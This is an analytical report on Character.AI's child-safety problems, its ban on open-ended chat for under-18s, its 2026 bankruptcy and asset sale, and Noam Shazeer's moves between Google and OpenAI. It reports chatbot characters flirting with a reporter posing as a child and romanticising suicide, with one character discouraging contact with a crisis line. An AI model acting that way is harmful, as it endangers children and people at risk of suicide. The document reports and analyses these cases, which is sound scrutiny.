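In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, ran a smaller test on a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. An adult reporter told the character that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Users had already held more than 3,000 conversations with the character. Character.AI later took it down, along with others the Bureau had flagged. The test shows how the character treated someone who claimed to be a child, but not whether an account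 registered to a child could have found it.

Futurism reporters had looked at the platform about a year earlier, shortly after Megan Garcia sued. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that they found many characters devoted to suicide. Some profiles claimed skill in suicide prevention, but the conversations romanticised suicide, and one character discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. A character that offers help with suicide prevention is doing the doctor's job, which Shazeer had said would need far more care than a friend's.

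Characters like these were possible because Character.AI let users invent their own. That feature was Shazeer's answer to the blandness of Siri and Alexa, but it meant the company had to police a huge number of personas it had not written.

No large company wants its name on a flirtatious Epstein, so in these cases Google's fear of embarrassment would probably have protected children too.

None of these tests can show how common harm was. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, and the testers held a small number of conversations with characters they had picked. The count of 3,000 conversations with the Epstein character doesn't measure it either, because nobody outside the company knows how many of those users were children or what the character said to them. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a random sample of real teenagers' chats.

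Showing that a companion chatbot caused harm is harder still. Lonely or troubled teenagers may be more likely to use one, so unhappiness among heavy users would not prove that the chatbot caused it. Researchers would have to compare them with similar teenagers who did not use it, or follow the same teenagers over time. Short tests could also understate the danger, because a reporter who chats for an afternoon cannot observe what ten months of daily conversation does to a 14-year-old.

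The tests therefore support the claim that there was a real safety problem to be cautious about. They don't show that LaMDA would have behaved the same way, or that Google held it back out of concern for children.

### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, its main attraction. It first limited their chats to two hours a day and set 25 November as the deadline for ending them. By then teenagers had been able to talk to its characters for just over three years.

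The company also introduced software to estimate users' ages. According to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the software based its estimate on which characters a person chose to talk to, along with other data from the site and third parties. Anyone it flagged as a minor would go to a restricted version.

In a statement quoted by Boyle, the company attributed the decision to news reports and inquiries from regulators about what teenagers might encounter. The American Bazaar reported that the company called the change "the right thing to do" given the questions about how teenagers "do, and should, interact with this new technology". It did not say that its chatbots had hurt anyone. It was facing several lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so it had reason to restrict the product even if its managers thought it was safe.

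*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* quotes Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, as telling The New York Times, "For teen users, chatbots are not the way for entertainment." Anand had taken a more relaxed view when Wired asked about his own young child's use of chatbots. Futurism quoted him as saying that the app was clearly presented as role-play and entertainment, so users would "never start going deep" believing that a character was a real companion.

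Anand's later comment is hard to reconcile with Shazeer's view that an AI friend is "just entertainment". Character.AI's choice of replacements is stronger evidence against that view. It removed the conversation but planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with its characters, keeping the parts that most resemble a comic book, so it evidently did not think the fiction was the problem. The company had also undercut the idea of a plain entertainment product in its marketing, which promised "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator.

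However, the ban is weak evidence about Shazeer himself. He had left the company more than a year before, and other people made the decision under pressure that did not exist when he spoke in 2023. The ban also did not apply to adults, so it is not evidence against the possibility that many of them use the characters as harmless fun.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages. She also worried about teenagers suddenly losing a character they had become attached to. She said the ban did nothing about the design features that create such attachments in both adults and children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes similar doubts about age checks, and praise from child safety advocates.

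The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in January 2026 that children could still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. If so, the ban mainly protected teenagers who gave their real age. He also objected to the new Stories feature, which he said let minors set up romantic and violent scenes between characters.

### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Colin Adams, by then its chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The bankruptcy therefore may not have resulted from neglecting safety.

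The company's accounts support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from Adams's court declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue from all sources had peaked at $5.3 million, which would not have covered computing at the 2026 rate, let alone salaries and legal fees.

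These figures count against a part of Shazeer's argument that has nothing to do with safety. He wanted a "massively valuable application" that would pay for larger models. Character.AI attracted millions of people, but they did not bring in enough money to run the chatbot, let alone to train a much bigger one. By 2026 the company was adapting open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to use, instead of building its own. Its costs were already far above its revenue in 2024, the year Shazeer left, which weakens the reply he might make that the company lost its best chance when its founders left.

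The bankruptcy also shows that when a start-up has little to lose, the losses can fall on people with claims against it. They may have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets, and the early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits.

Within days, state attorneys general told the court in a notice that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice made this allegation but was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale. In November, 42 of the attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' data. They said 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child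 Data*.

The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the brand, apps, website and AI models, and plans to keep the chatbot running. Disney bid $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

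Under the terms of the sale, no accounts belonging to under-18s will go to the new owner, but this depends on knowing which accounts those are. If a child got past the ban with a false birthdate, their chat history could presumably be transferred along with those of adults.

### Bard and the word "ever"

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, five months before Shazeer said that large companies have too much brand risk to "ever launch anything fun". Bard at first ran on a version of LaMDA, the technology that he and De Freitas had tried to get Google to release.

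The brand risk was real. In February 2023, a Google advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That is ten times the hypothetical cost of a scandal in the earlier example, although the share price could recover and investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft. Google still released Bard the next month.

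Google's situation changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, writes that ChatGPT created an emergency that pushed Google into a different gear. Google now risked losing users by waiting as well as by launching. This fits Shazeer's April 2023 explanation but not the stronger version he gave in August, because a company that weighs risk against gain will launch once the gain is large enough.

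Bard's release is also some evidence against the idea that safety alone had held LaMDA back, since a rival's success did not make LaMDA any safer. But Google had continued to work on the model after the founders left, and it first released Bard as an experiment with limited access. Executives could have believed that the chatbot was unready in 2021 and acceptable in 2023. The timing suggests that competition was the main reason for the release, but it does not prove that the earlier concern was insincere.

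Shazeer could fairly answer that Bard, a general assistant closer to Siri than to Character.AI, wasn't what he meant by "fun". Meta is a better test. It is also a huge company that depends on advertising, and it put AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, so a large company could launch something close to Character.AI.

Meta's experience also supports Shazeer's point about the risk. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesperson said that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had removed them, according to Nolan's article. Meta then announced controls that would let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters. A nervous executive at Google might have predicted this sort of scandal, which involved both Meta's reputation and the treatment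 of children.

### The 2024 deal

Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google under a deal made in August 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn writes that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the reported $2.7 billion. Google did not buy Character.AI, which kept its name, apps and users and continued to run the chatbot until its bankruptcy.

Google thus paid for the founders and their technology but left behind the product that Shazeer had said a large company could never launch. The structure of the deal is consistent with two explanations. Google may still have thought a companion chatbot was too great a risk to its brand, or it may simply have wanted Shazeer to work on Gemini, its main family of AI models, and had no use for a site full of fictional characters. If Google did hope to keep its name away from Character.AI, it failed, because the families sued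 Google as well.

Shazeer's return to Google seems less of a reversal given his full answer in 2023, when he said he wanted a billion dollars or more to spend on a model. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, or about $166 million a year, and its revenue never came close to that. Judging by the company's accounts, Google could afford the models he wanted to build and Character.AI could not, which would explain why he was willing to go back to an employer whose caution he had left to escape.

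Moyo notes that Google made him a technical co-lead of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) reports that many people credited him with helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. For almost two years, he helped lead work on a chatbot that Google offered to the public under its own brand. This differed from his earlier years there, when executives had refused even a demo, but it is little evidence of whether Google would have let him launch a companion.

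### The move to OpenAI

Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI. He wrote that it had been "a difficult decision to move on" and that he was "incredibly proud" of the team at Google and what they had built together. He made no complaint, and a Google spokesperson thanked him for his contributions.

Others quickly supplied a reason. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, wrote that people who knew Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, thought Shazeer's old criticisms still applied. Current and former employees told him its culture was bureaucratic and highly risk-averse. Alphabet's defenders replied, much as Dean had in 2022, that the company has more to lose than a start-up.

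A 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人*, goes further and attributes his departure to bureaucracy. It describes reviews in several departments holding up conversational products for months. It also mentions friction over Google's limits on what employees could say internally, and reports that the company had deleted some of his contentious posts.

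Kahn's account is the more careful of the two. He acknowledged that Shazeer had not publicly explained the move and that he did not know Shazeer personally. He also considered money as a motive, since OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, but thought it unlikely for someone already so rich. His sources are good evidence that some people at Google found the company slow, but much weaker evidence of why Shazeer left.

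Shazeer's choice of OpenAI doesn't fit the brand-risk explanation especially well either. In 2026 OpenAI was no longer a small company with little reputation to lose, and it was preparing for a stock market listing, which usually makes a company more careful about scandal. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, welcomed Shazeer as the head of architecture research, a job concerned with how models are designed. If Shazeer's main frustration was still that he couldn't launch things, he might have asked to run a product instead.
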